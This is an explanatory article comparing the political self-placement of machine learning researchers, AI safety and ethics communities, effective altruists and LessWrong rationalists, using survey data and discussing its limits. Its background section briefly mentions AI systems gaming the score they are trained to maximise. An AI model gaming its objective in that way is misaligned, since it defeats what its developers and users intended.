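# Political and ideological leanings of AI safety, AI ethics and machine learning researchers

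## Who are the three communities, and how can their politics be measured?

Three overlapping research communities build artificial intelligence (AI) and study its dangers. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is scholarship on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Machine learning, the study of methods by which computers learn from data, is the much larger field around them both. Governments take advice from all three communities, and since 2023 American politicians and commentators have cast both AI ethics and AI safety as partisan projects. Whether those labels fit is partly an empirical question, but the evidence is uneven. Surveys cover machine learning researchers fairly well and safety researchers barely, and no known survey covers AI ethics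 scholars.

### Safety, ethics and machine learning

AI safety grew up largely outside universities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than people might cause human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the warning into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the score it is trained to maximise. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, do much of the technical work; others write policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference for safety alone. New work often appears as preprints (papers posted online before review) or on the forum LessWrong. In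 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research says this is because even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in this field.

AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If a hiring program rejects too many women, a safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to look for the history of unequal hiring that the program now repeats at scale. The main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society is nearly as large. In their 2027 call for papers, FAccT's organisers invite work from law, philosophy and anthropology as well as computer science, and list "justice, power, and inequality" among the topics. They rule out "purely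 hypothetical concerns" but welcome sociotechnical approaches to AI safety, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it.

Most machine learning researchers work on neither safety nor ethics. They try to make models more accurate, make training more efficient or prove theorems about learning, and they publish at general conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or at ACL if they work on language. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT, held between 2020 and 2025. Only 6,442, about 6%, passed their filter for safety or ethics.

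The borders between the communities are blurry, so who counts as a "safety researcher" depends a good deal on how the researchers are classified. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would include nearly all of AI ethics, and they argue that it doesn't fit how people in safety talk about their field. Co-authorship suggests a firmer line, since 83.1% of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller mapped stayed within one community. But when they sorted authors with at least two papers by the keywords in their work, 51% came out as mixed.

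### Effective altruists and rationalists

Two social movements overlap with AI safety, and people often treat them as the same thing. Effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, supplies a large share of safety's researchers and funding. The rationalists are the community around the sites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, where much early thinking about AI risk appeared. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker with roots in EA, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and partners.

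Still, many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and not on AI, and safety has become a popular subject in ordinary computer science departments. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked a small group of safety experts about the connection between EA and AI safety. A majority thought that engaging with EA generally improves people's safety work. But a majority also thought that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand.

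A poll of effective altruists, such as the long-running EA Survey, is therefore only indirect evidence about safety researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of safety researchers were effective altruists and that 75% of effective altruists leaned left. If the effective altruists in safety were typical of the movement, those who leaned left would make up 45% of safety researchers (0.60 × 0.75). The politics of the other 40% of the field would be unknown, so the total left-leaning share could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The effective altruists in safety may also be atypical, since people drawn to technical work can have different politics from people drawn to global health.

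### What each measure captures

The most common measure is left-right self-placement, in which survey respondents place themselves on a scale from left to right. The American baseline comes from YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a poll of 3,288 US adult citizens in November and December 2024. In that poll, 26% placed themselves on the far left, left or centre-left, 24% in the centre, and 34% on the centre-right, right or far right. YouGov used the same scale in a poll of 3,363 adults a year later.

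| Self-placement | YouGov, late 2024 | YouGov, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6% | 9% |
| Left | 11% | 15% |
| Centre-left | 9% | 9% |
| Centre | 24% | 21% |
| Centre-right | 11% | 10% |
| Right | 16% | 17% |
| Far right | 7% | 5% |
| Not sure | 15% | 14% |

The left's share rose by seven points between the two polls, so a survey of researchers should be compared with the poll closest to it in date. Self-placement is easy to collect and compare, but it measures identity rather than what people want the government to do. It also depends on where each person thinks the middle is. In the 2025 poll, 49% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats placed the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer on the far left. About as many far-left Americans placed him right of centre as on the far left. Similarly, a researcher whose colleagues are nearly all on the left may tick "centre" while holding views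 that most voters would call left.

Self-chosen labels such as "liberal" convey more, but people disagree about what they mean. Polls give similar figures for how many Americans call themselves liberal, with Gallup finding about 25% by telephone and YouGov 26% online. But in YouGov's 2024 poll, 11% of those who called themselves "liberal" but not "very liberal" placed themselves right of centre. In *Self-reported political ideology*, Yeung and Quek (2024) found that Americans' understanding of "liberal" and "conservative" matches the conventional definitions only weakly and varies between social groups.

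The label "libertarian" is also an imperfect measure, because people can hold some libertarian ideas, such as support for wide individual and economic freedom and a small state, without using the name. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) asked technology entrepreneurs whether they would like a government that did nothing beyond defence and policing, and 23.5% agreed, though very few in the pilot surveys had called themselves libertarians. The question is not a clear test of libertarianism either, since 43.8% of ordinary Democrats also agreed.

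Party registration is useful because it is an act on the public record. In roughly thirty US states, voters can register with a party, and researchers can match names to the rolls. However, Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, has no party registration, and the many foreign citizens in machine learning do not appear on any state's rolls. People without a registered party are also not necessarily moderate. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 20% of independents who leaned Democratic called themselves far left, compared with 8% of "not very strong" Democrats.

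Political donations cost money, so they are harder to fake than survey answers. Federal campaigns must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200, so analysts can add up the donations from a company's staff. But most people never give that much, and the law bars foreigners without permanent residence from giving at all. An employer's name also doesn't distinguish its researchers from its lawyers. Where surveys and donation records both exist, analysts can check one against the other. In Broockman and colleagues' survey, 75.2% of the entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 8.8% Donald Trump, and the industry's donations leaned the same way. However, donors may dislike parts of a candidate's platform, so a donation doesn't show their views on particular issues.

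Moral-values questionnaires measure what people consider when they judge right and wrong, without asking about political parties. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Such scores may help explain why a group holds its views, and they let people reveal a leaning without choosing a side. However, they are poor at distinguishing between positions held by people of similar temperament. For example, an anarchist and a libertarian may both score low on authority but disagree about most other things.

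No known poll covers AI ethics scholars, so most of the evidence about their politics comes from what they publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks and remedies in the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, though they were studying research problems rather than politics. Texts show which arguments a community rewards but not how an author votes, and readers can easily mistake the views of a few prolific or combative writers for those of a quieter majority. The results also depend on which texts are included. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. They also warn against assuming that everyone in safety is a committed longtermist (someone who gives the far future great moral weight) or that AI ethics is only the study of fair algorithms.

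### Why one line is not enough

A market liberal and a socialist may both favour open immigration, same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but the market liberal wants low taxes and light regulation, while the socialist wants public ownership of large firms. A scale built from the social questions would place both on the left, while one that averages all the questions would place the market liberal in the centre, alongside people with no strong opinions.

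Many technology entrepreneurs are liberal on taxes and healthcare but conservative on labor regulation. Among those Broockman and colleagues surveyed, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. Yet 82% also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. The respondents were founders and chief executives, not researchers. But computer science students at Stanford already held many of the same views, while biology students did not, so the pattern may partly extend to researchers.

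The general public's political views do not fit on a single scale either. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, found that a single dimension explained 32% of the variation in 60,000 Americans' answers to 46 policy questions. They also point out that a "moderate" score often hides strong views that pull in opposite directions. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted US adults into nine groups by their values. Using separate economic and social scales works better than using one, and it also shows how rare market liberals are. In Echelon Insights' *2025 Political Tribes Briefing* (2025), just 5% of voters were economically conservative and socially liberal.

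Political labels are even harder to compare across countries, and machine learning is an international field. In the United States, "liberal" usually means on the left. In Sweden, the Liberals are a centre-right party that joined a government led by the conservative Moderates in 2022, and people who aren't on the left may still support tax-funded healthcare. The difference is greater in China. According to SCCEI's *Is there a Political "Left" or "Right" in China?*, a Stanford summary of work by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, Chinese views do not line up neatly from left to right. Support for markets tends to go with support for democracy and weaker nationalism, while support for state control of the economy tends to go with support for authoritarian rule and traditional values. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Pan and Xu therefore place conservatism on the left and liberalism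 on the right, so a Chinese and an American researcher who both tick "left" on a survey may disagree on most political questions.

### Who answers

All the survey measures depend on who replies. The EA Survey and most surveys of safety researchers use opt-in samples, which consist of people who chose to answer an open invitation and may not represent the group. The invitation is typically a link on a forum that the keenest members read most. The surveys of AI researchers by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues and by Pew instead invited people from lists of experts. YouGov's respondents also come from an opt-in panel, but YouGov can correct for some of the imbalance by using census and election results to give more weight to people from under-represented groups. In the 2024 poll, the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 127 times as much as the least heavily weighted. Surveys of alignment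 researchers can't be corrected in this way because there is no census of alignment researchers to compare them with.

Surveys that start from a list still face non-response. Broockman and colleagues wrote to 4,245 technology founders and chief executives and heard from 691, or 16%. Having the list let them compare those who replied with everyone on it, and they found that people whose companies had closed were under-represented. This comparison will not reveal whether willingness to answer depends on politics itself, and conservatives in a left-leaning profession might well prefer to keep quiet.

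Results from small subgroups also vary by chance. Justen and colleagues invited 54 safety experts and 19 answered, 11 of whom did technical work. If a share p of a random sample of n people give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way among 11 people and about 10 among 100. The formula assumes random selection, but these 19 were not randomly selected. Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at their own organisation happened to know.

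## Where do machine learning researchers stand politically?

Most machine learning researchers place themselves on the left, though seldom on the far left. The best evidence is in the appendix of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey in which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the American public whether a machine could ever have feelings. They also asked both groups where they stood between left and right.

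### Answers on a scale from 0 to 10

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random sample of 10,550 people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The emails mentioned AI but did not otherwise reveal the survey's topic, and 9,407 were delivered. Of the people who received them, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question, and each was paid the equivalent of $50. To survey the public, the team recruited 825 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and matched them to the population by sex, age, ethnicity and party.

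All respondents saw a slider from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and 459 researchers and 742 members of the public marked a position on it.

| Position | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left) | 23 (5.0%) | 87 (11.7%) |
| 1 | 37 (8.1%) | 59 (8.0%) |
| 2 | 81 (17.6%) | 62 (8.4%) |
| 3 | 110 (24.0%) | 56 (7.5%) |
| 4 | 68 (14.8%) | 65 (8.8%) |
| 5 | 66 (14.4%) | 136 (18.3%) |
| 6 | 35 (7.6%) | 77 (10.4%) |
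| 7 | 27 (5.9%) | 59 (8.0%) |
| 8 | 6 (1.3%) | 48 (6.5%) |
| 9 | 2 (0.4%) | 47 (6.3%) |
| 10 (right) | 4 (0.9%) | 46 (6.2%) |

Of the 459 researchers, 319 (69.5%) were left of the midpoint, 66 (14.4%) were on it and 74 (16.1%) were to the right. Of the 742 members of the public, 329 (44.3%) were left of the midpoint, 136 (18.3%) were on it and 277 (37.3%) were to the right. The left therefore outnumbered the right by 4.3 to 1 among researchers and by 1.2 to 1 among the public. On the scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), the average position calculated from the table was 3.56 for researchers and 4.63 for the public.

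Besides the one-point gap, researchers' answers were less spread out than the American public's. More than half of researchers (56%) chose 2, 3 or 4, compared with a quarter of the public. Researchers were less likely than the public to choose either end of the scale. At the far left, 13% of researchers chose 0 or 1, compared with 20% of the public, and at the far right, 1% chose 9 or 10, compared with 13%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was 2.0 points for researchers and 3.0 for the public.

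The public sample probably leaned further left than the country does. It was nearly even by party, with 31% Democrats and 30% Republicans, but more people placed themselves on the left than on the right. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, more people placed themselves on the right than on the left. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because YouGov offered "centre" as an option and someone who chose 4 on a slider might well have picked it. Counting everyone from 4 to 6 as centrist, and leaving out the people who told YouGov they were not sure, roughly allows for this.

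| Group | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, May 2024 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Prolific public, May 2024 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| YouGov public, late 2024 | 31% | 29% | 40% |

By this stricter count, a majority of the researchers are still on the left, and using YouGov's poll instead of the Prolific sample widens the gap between them and ordinary Americans. Positions on a slider correspond only loosely to a set of labels, so the exact size of the gap means little.

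### How far the numbers can be trusted

For a random sample of 459, the margin of error on the 69.5% figure is about four percentage points either way. Non-response is a bigger worry, since more than nine in ten of the researchers who got the email never took part. But only a very lopsided response could overturn the result. If machine learning researchers were split evenly between the left and everyone else, those on the left would have had to answer at 2.3 times the rate of the others (319 ÷ 140) to produce these figures. If left and right were equally common, the left would have had to answer at 4.3 times the rate of the right. The invitation revealed only that the survey was about AI, so it is unlikely to have caused such a difference.

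Some participants skipped the political question. Among the researchers, 525 said how religious they were but only 459 gave their political position, a difference of 66. Among the public, the difference was only 11 (753 versus 742). The researchers who didn't answer may have been conservatives in a left-leaning profession, or people from countries where "left" and "right" mean little or where political questions feel unsafe. Even if all 66 were on the right, 61% of the 525 would be on the left and 27% on the right.

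About 78% of the researchers in the sample worked or studied at universities and 17.5% in industry. Roughly two thirds of the sample were 35 or younger. Of those who gave an academic rank, 42% were PhD students. Dreksler and colleagues suggest a separate survey of the people developing the most advanced systems. Respondents could name AI safety, AI ethics or fairness as areas of expertise, but the published tables do not show those specialists' politics separately.

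Nationality complicates the comparison with the public much more. The public sample was entirely American, while 45% of the researchers lived in North America, 33% in Europe and 18% in Asia. Only 15% were originally from North America, compared with 49% from Asia and 33% from Europe. The 69.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many American researchers vote for Democrats, and "left" may not have meant the same thing to all respondents. Dreksler and colleagues did not publish the political answers by region.

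Respondents do seem to have shared some understanding of the scale. In both samples, people further to the right were more likely to think that society should protect the welfare of businesses, and Dreksler and colleagues found a markedly stronger link among the researchers. If half the researchers had read the scale backwards or picked numbers at random, the link should have been weak. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many relationships it tested, so it is only supporting evidence.

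### Business, bias and regulation

Researchers hardly differed from the public on some policy questions. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of business corporations for their own sake, 47% of researchers and 49% of the public agreed. For the environment, the figures were 90% and 91%. Researchers were about as supportive of business as the public even though they stood further left on average and left-wing respondents in both groups were less supportive of business. A researcher and an ordinary American who both chose 4 on the political scale may therefore well disagree about companies, with the researcher more sympathetic to them.

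The researchers were more hesitant than the public about regulating AI systems with subjective experience (the capacity to perceive and feel). When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should pass rules for such systems now, 66% of the public agreed. Among the researchers, 41% were in favour and 40% against. Two thirds of the researchers also opposed banning these systems. Most were still open to regulation in principle, since 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems, compared with 70% of the public. Most respondents doubted that such systems existed, so a researcher could reasonably think it too early to write rules for them without objecting to rules for hiring software.

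Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of regulating AI now. Dreksler and colleagues highlight no such pattern among researchers, but they could easily have missed a modest one because each respondent saw only seven of the fourteen statements on governance and risk. About 260 researchers saw each statement, and perhaps 40 of them were right of centre.

In a second large survey, Pew Research Center asked about regulation in more ordinary terms. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 1,013 experts living in the United States, who answered between August and October 2024. Pew built its list from speakers and authors at 21 conferences, including NeurIPS and AAAI, but also FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, as well as business events such as the AI Summit New York.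 "Expert" is thus a wider category here than "machine learning researcher". About 13% of the 7,933 people on the final list took part. Pew describes them by gender, race and ethnicity, employment and sector, but splits answers by party only for the public, so the survey cannot be used to check the left-right figures above.

Views on AI regulation are a poor guide to party. McClain and colleagues asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Too little regulation was the greater worry for 56% of the experts, and for 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans in the general public. The experts' closeness to Republicans on this question probably doesn't reflect their politics. Before the 2024 election at least, majorities of nearly every group seem to have wanted more regulation than they expected to get, and the experts' attitudes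 to AI probably came partly from their work. They were much more optimistic about AI than the public, with 56% expecting it to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

At universities, 60% of experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. The two groups differed less about the government, with 56% of the academics and 48% of the company staff doubting that it would regulate AI effectively. Dreksler and colleagues' sample had four academics for every person in industry, so it may reflect views in university departments more than views in AI companies.

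The experts were also not unusually worried about discrimination, a cause associated with the left in American politics. In Pew's survey, 55% of them were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, the same share as among the public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in autumn 2019 about how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems. Compared with a US public sample from 2018, the researchers put slightly more weight on bias in criminal justice and less on bias in hiring. Both surveys suggest that researchers can lean left without sharing the priorities of AI ethics.

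### Trust in international bodies and distrust of armies

Zhang and colleagues concentrated on trust, military work and safety. They took background details such as workplace and country of undergraduate degree from public sources, and do not list party affiliation among them. Still, some of their questions touched on matters that divide American parties. They asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

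The researchers gave the United Nations an average score of 1.74, compared with 1.06 from the American public. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. American liberals generally think better of the UN and worse of the military than conservatives do, so these answers are consistent with a left-leaning profession. They are also consistent with an international one, since a French or Indian scientist working in California has less reason to trust the US military than someone born in the United States, whatever their views on domestic policy.

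In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of the same researchers strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to build such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, although people do not always carry out the threats they make in surveys. This looks more like an objection to a particular use of AI than a general hostility to armies.

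Researchers' views also varied with where they had studied. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to reduce the risks from competition between the United States and China over AI. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents with first degrees from China averaged 2.26, those with American first degrees 1.90 and those with European first degrees 1.59. The difference between the Chinese-educated and American-educated groups was not statistically significant. The US public averaged 2.52, compared with 1.77 for the researchers overall. These findings predate ChatGPT, and researchers' trust in particular companies and governments may have changed a great deal since 2019.

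### Is the leaning peculiar to machine learning?

Much of this leftward lean is probably what one would expect of any group of young, secular academics. American professionals were the most Republican occupational class in the 1950s and the most Democratic by 1996. In 2016 Democrats received roughly nine in ten political donations from people working in academia, the arts, journalism and activism. Among the 393 researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey who chose a side, 81% chose the left. Donors care more about politics than most people, and many foreign researchers can't legally donate, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But they are no evidence that machine learning researchers are to the left of other academics.

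Religion probably explains part of the gap with the public. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 61% of the researchers chose the lowest point on a seven-point scale of religiosity, compared with 33% of the public. In the United States, people with no religion lean well to the left, as do young people and people with postgraduate degrees. However, 85% of the sample were men, which should make it more conservative, since American men are on average more conservative than women. A fair comparison would need to match the researchers with people of the same age, sex, education, religion and country.

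The best evidence that tech workers are politically distinctive comes from *Liberal and anti-establishment*, an article in *The Sociological Review* by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They compared American tech workers with employees in other industries and found an unusual combination of left-liberal views on social equality, economic redistribution and environmentalism with a distaste for established authority. In an interview on the institute's page *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling says that only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no other sector was as anti-establishment. The institute goes further in its press release, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, claiming that no other sector leaned as far left and citing tech workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020. The interview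 is safer to rely on because it includes the exception for arts and entertainment.

Selling attributes the pattern to the tech profession rather than to tech firms. If that is right, a programmer at a bank should be politically closer to a programmer at Google than to the bank's own cashiers. Many machine learning researchers write software, so they might have picked up the politics of programmers before they published any papers. How programmers acquired those politics is less clear. Selling mentions time spent in online culture from a young age, university education and high intelligence as possible explanations. If university education is the main cause, the tech profession is unusual mainly because nearly everyone in it went to university, unlike in most industries.

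There is some evidence that education does not fully explain researchers' politics. American engineers in computing and electronics are less conservative than those in manufacturing, although engineers mostly have similar degrees. This difference does not show that working with computers changes anyone's politics, because computing jobs cluster in liberal cities, where liberal engineers may prefer to live.

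Selling and Strimling found that tech leaders were more conservative than their employees, with the fourth largest gap among the eighteen sectors they studied. But tech leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, so much of the gap came from how far left their employees were. This is consistent with Broockman and colleagues' survey, in which most founders were Democrats. One of the researchers recalls in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* that the result confused readers who had expected hard-line libertarians. Chief executives have since made a show of good relations with Donald Trump, but workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple still donated overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*.

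Selling also thinks that employees' politics affect what they build, and gives ChatGPT's alertness to racism and sexism as an example. The example is weak because a chatbot's answers depend on the text it learned from, the judgments of the people paid to rate its replies, and the company's fear of bad publicity. Any of these could produce the same alertness in a firm full of conservatives.

European evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. In *The high-tech elite*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) used European Social Survey responses from 2012 to 2020 to study tech workers' values. They found that tech workers had a liberal outlook, valuing openness to change, individualism and concern for all people, and giving little weight to conservative values. But they challenge the idea that tech workers are a completely distinct group or all share the same values. The study measured basic values,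 so it doesn't show how European tech workers vote or what tax rates they favour.

Tech workers outside the United States tend to share the cultural liberalism of their American counterparts, but not their economic views or their suspicion of the establishment. This is a reason to doubt that Selling and Strimling's full description applies to machine learning researchers, most of whom grew up outside the country. The researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues do not seem especially anti-establishment either. They distrusted armies and the US and Chinese governments, but they most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, followed by the European Union, all of which are establishment institutions.

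## How do effective altruists and rationalists identify politically?

Effective altruists lean left about as often as machine learning researchers do, but far fewer place themselves on the right. Rationalists are mostly on the left too, but a quarter to a third of LessWrong survey respondents call themselves libertarians. Both movements have polled their members for more than a decade.

### The EA Survey

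Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey every year or two and has asked about politics in most waves since 2014. Respondents can place themselves on a scale from left to right, or choose "libertarian" or "other". *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, reports on a wave that 3,567 people completed. Of those who answered the politics question, 76.6% leaned left (36.8% left and 39.8% centre-left) and 2.9% leaned right. The sample was slightly more left-wing than the 2019 sample.

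The first version of the 2022 charts put the left at only 63.6% because its total included people who hadn't answered the question, about one respondent in six. The analysts found no sign that people skipped this question more than others at a similar point in the survey, so most of those who left it blank had probably tired of answering rather than hidden their views.

The latest available political figures come from the 2024 wave, which had 2,078 respondents. In that wave, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The left outnumbered the right by about 16 to 1, down from 26 to 1 in 2022. Over the decade, the centre-left has grown steadily, while the libertarian share fell and then stayed fairly flat.

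The left's share in the 2024 EA Survey almost matches the 69.5% that Dreksler and colleagues found among machine learning researchers, but the right's share is far below the 16.1% they found. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because libertarians had to place themselves on the left, on the right or in the middle of Dreksler and colleagues' slider. But even if every libertarian in the EA Survey had chosen the right, the right's share would have been only 11.8%.

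### Why are there so few conservatives?

The near-absence of conservatives bothers some members. In the discussion of the 2022 results, one member who identified as centre-right and libertarian argued that many people would take a similar imbalance in sex or race as evidence of discrimination.

Age explains little of the leftward lean, even though the median respondent was about 30. Among American effective altruists in 2022, 77% leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of 37 to 1. Among all Americans aged 18 to 29, 34% are liberal and 23% conservative, or about 1.5 to 1, according to figures the analysts quoted. Education explains no more, since 36% of Americans with postgraduate degrees call themselves liberal and 27% conservative. People who attended selective universities may lean further left than that, but only 18.4% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 25.

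Conservatives are also less likely to have heard of effective altruism. The analysts' own polling suggests that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of it. As a rough way to adjust for this, doubling the ratio among young Americans gives 3 to 1, which leaves most of the imbalance unexplained.

The remaining explanations are harder to measure. EA involves caring about strangers abroad, animals and future generations, while conservatives may put more weight on their own family, church and country. Religious conservatives also have their own charities. A lopsided membership may then perpetuate itself, because people tend to avoid groups where nobody seems to share their outlook. The analysts suggested showing conservatives and liberals different descriptions of EA, some mentioning conservative members, to see whether their interest changed. Without a test like this, the survey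 can't show whether the movement puts conservatives off or never appealed to them.

Another commenter thought the imbalance came largely from the labels. On this view, effective altruists are educated urban professionals who say "left" to signal which group they belong to, but their real ideology is a technocratic liberalism that would once have suited a moderate Republican and would now suit a British Liberal Democrat. This is probably partly right, but it doesn't explain why more than a third of respondents chose "left" when "centre-left" was on the list. The international membership doesn't explain the result either, since the political split was broadly similar in most of the countries with many respondents.

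### Did leftists leave or change their minds?

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of respondents who called themselves simply "left" fell by 28.8%. This implies that the left fell from 36.8% of the sample to about 26% and the centre-left rose to about 44%. The number of respondents also fell by about 40%. One reader of the results concluded that leftists had quit the movement after its recent scandals, the largest of which was the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor.

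The survey team could test this because more than 90% of respondents in each wave had logged in or given an email address. They looked for each 2022 respondent in the 2024 data and counted how many were missing.

| Position in 2022 | People | Missing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 77% |
| Centre-left | 1,083 | 73% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% |
| Centre-right | 61 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 83% |
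| Libertarian | 152 | 72% |

Most people in every group were lost to follow-up. The rate was nearly the same for leftists and centrists and somewhat higher for right-leaning people, though there were only 79 of them at the start.

The team then compared the answers of people they could identify in both waves. Of the 228 who were on the left in 2022, 154 were still there in 2024, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left, four to the centre and one to the centre-right. People on the centre-left changed less, with 84% staying there and 11% moving to the centre.

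The movement between "left" and "centre-left" is too one-sided to be noise alone. Sixty-one people moved from left to centre-left and only seven moved from centre-left to left, even though the centre-left group was larger. Some of this could be noise, since a person whose views lie between the two might tick either on a given day, but noise should move people in both directions.

The case against an exodus of leftists is a little weaker than the team suggested. They saw very little difference between the shares of the left and the centre-left who did not reappear, but a gap of nearly five percentage points between two groups of about a thousand is probably more than chance. In the team's own figures, leftists made up about 37% of the people who gave a political position in 2022 and could be matched, and a little under 34% of those who reappeared. Changes of label among those who reappeared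 then reduced the left's share to roughly 24%. So some leftists may well have quit, but people who stayed and moved towards the centre account for most of the decline.

People who disappeared from the survey have not necessarily left EA, since some skipped it or used a different email address. The left's share in 2022 was also unusually high compared with the three previous results, so part of the later fall may be a return to the trend. In answers to an EA Survey question about what people personally disliked about EA, roughly twice as many complained that it was too left-wing or "woke" as that it was too capitalist. Very few people gave either answer, so this is only weak evidence that the movement's politics had not driven leftists away in large numbers.

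### LessWrong's surveys

LessWrong users have surveyed one another on and off since 2009. Respondents choose a political label instead of a position between left and right, and the list doesn't include "centrist" or "moderate". People in the middle therefore have to choose something like "liberal" or "libertarian", or skip the question. The 2023 census had a separate box for other labels, where the most common entries were "centrist" (17 people) and "none" (16).

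| Label | 2011 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 34.5% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 32.3% | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat, socialist, green or communist | 27.1% | 24.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| Conservative or reactionary | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Other or no answer | 3.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The 2011 figures are shares of all 1,090 respondents, while later figures are shares of those who answered the question. The 2011 survey also offered fewer labels. It included "socialist" but not "social democrat", and had no labels for greens or reactionaries, all of which later versions added.

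Libertarians came first only in the 2022 survey, which is the least reliable of the four. *2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) reports 186 respondents, 165 of whom gave a political label. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser who now runs the census, says it was a mistake to let people write in their own answer under "Other". Some of them would otherwise have picked a label from the list, and liberals may have been especially likely to write in something more exact. Even without that problem, the margin of error on the libertarians' 33.9% would be about seven points either way. Liberals came first again in 2023, after Screwtape removed the write-in option from the main question.

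The same survey asked about particular issues on scales from 1 to 5. Across all political labels, respondents averaged 4.2 on abortion, where 5 was the most pro-choice answer, and 4.1 on immigration, where 5 meant open or nearly open borders. They averaged 2.7 on taxes and 2.8 on the minimum wage, slightly in favour of lowering both, but they also favoured a basic income, at 3.7. These averages are close to the market-liberal combination that few American voters hold, though milder on economics. They may include both social democrats who want higher taxes and libertarians who want lower ones.

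Few American respondents were Republicans. Screwtape counts 36 Democrats, but reports 2 Republicans in one list and 7 in another.

The 2024 census asked its 279 respondents which political identity they found hardest to empathise with. Communists came first with 22.3%, followed by reactionaries with 21.9% and conservatives with 10.2%. Only 1.9% chose libertarians and 0.9% social democrats, so these two camps, which supply most of the members, seem to have little trouble empathising with each other. They also share a dislike of concentrated power, with 61% of respondents wanting power to be more dispersed and 8% wanting it more centralised.

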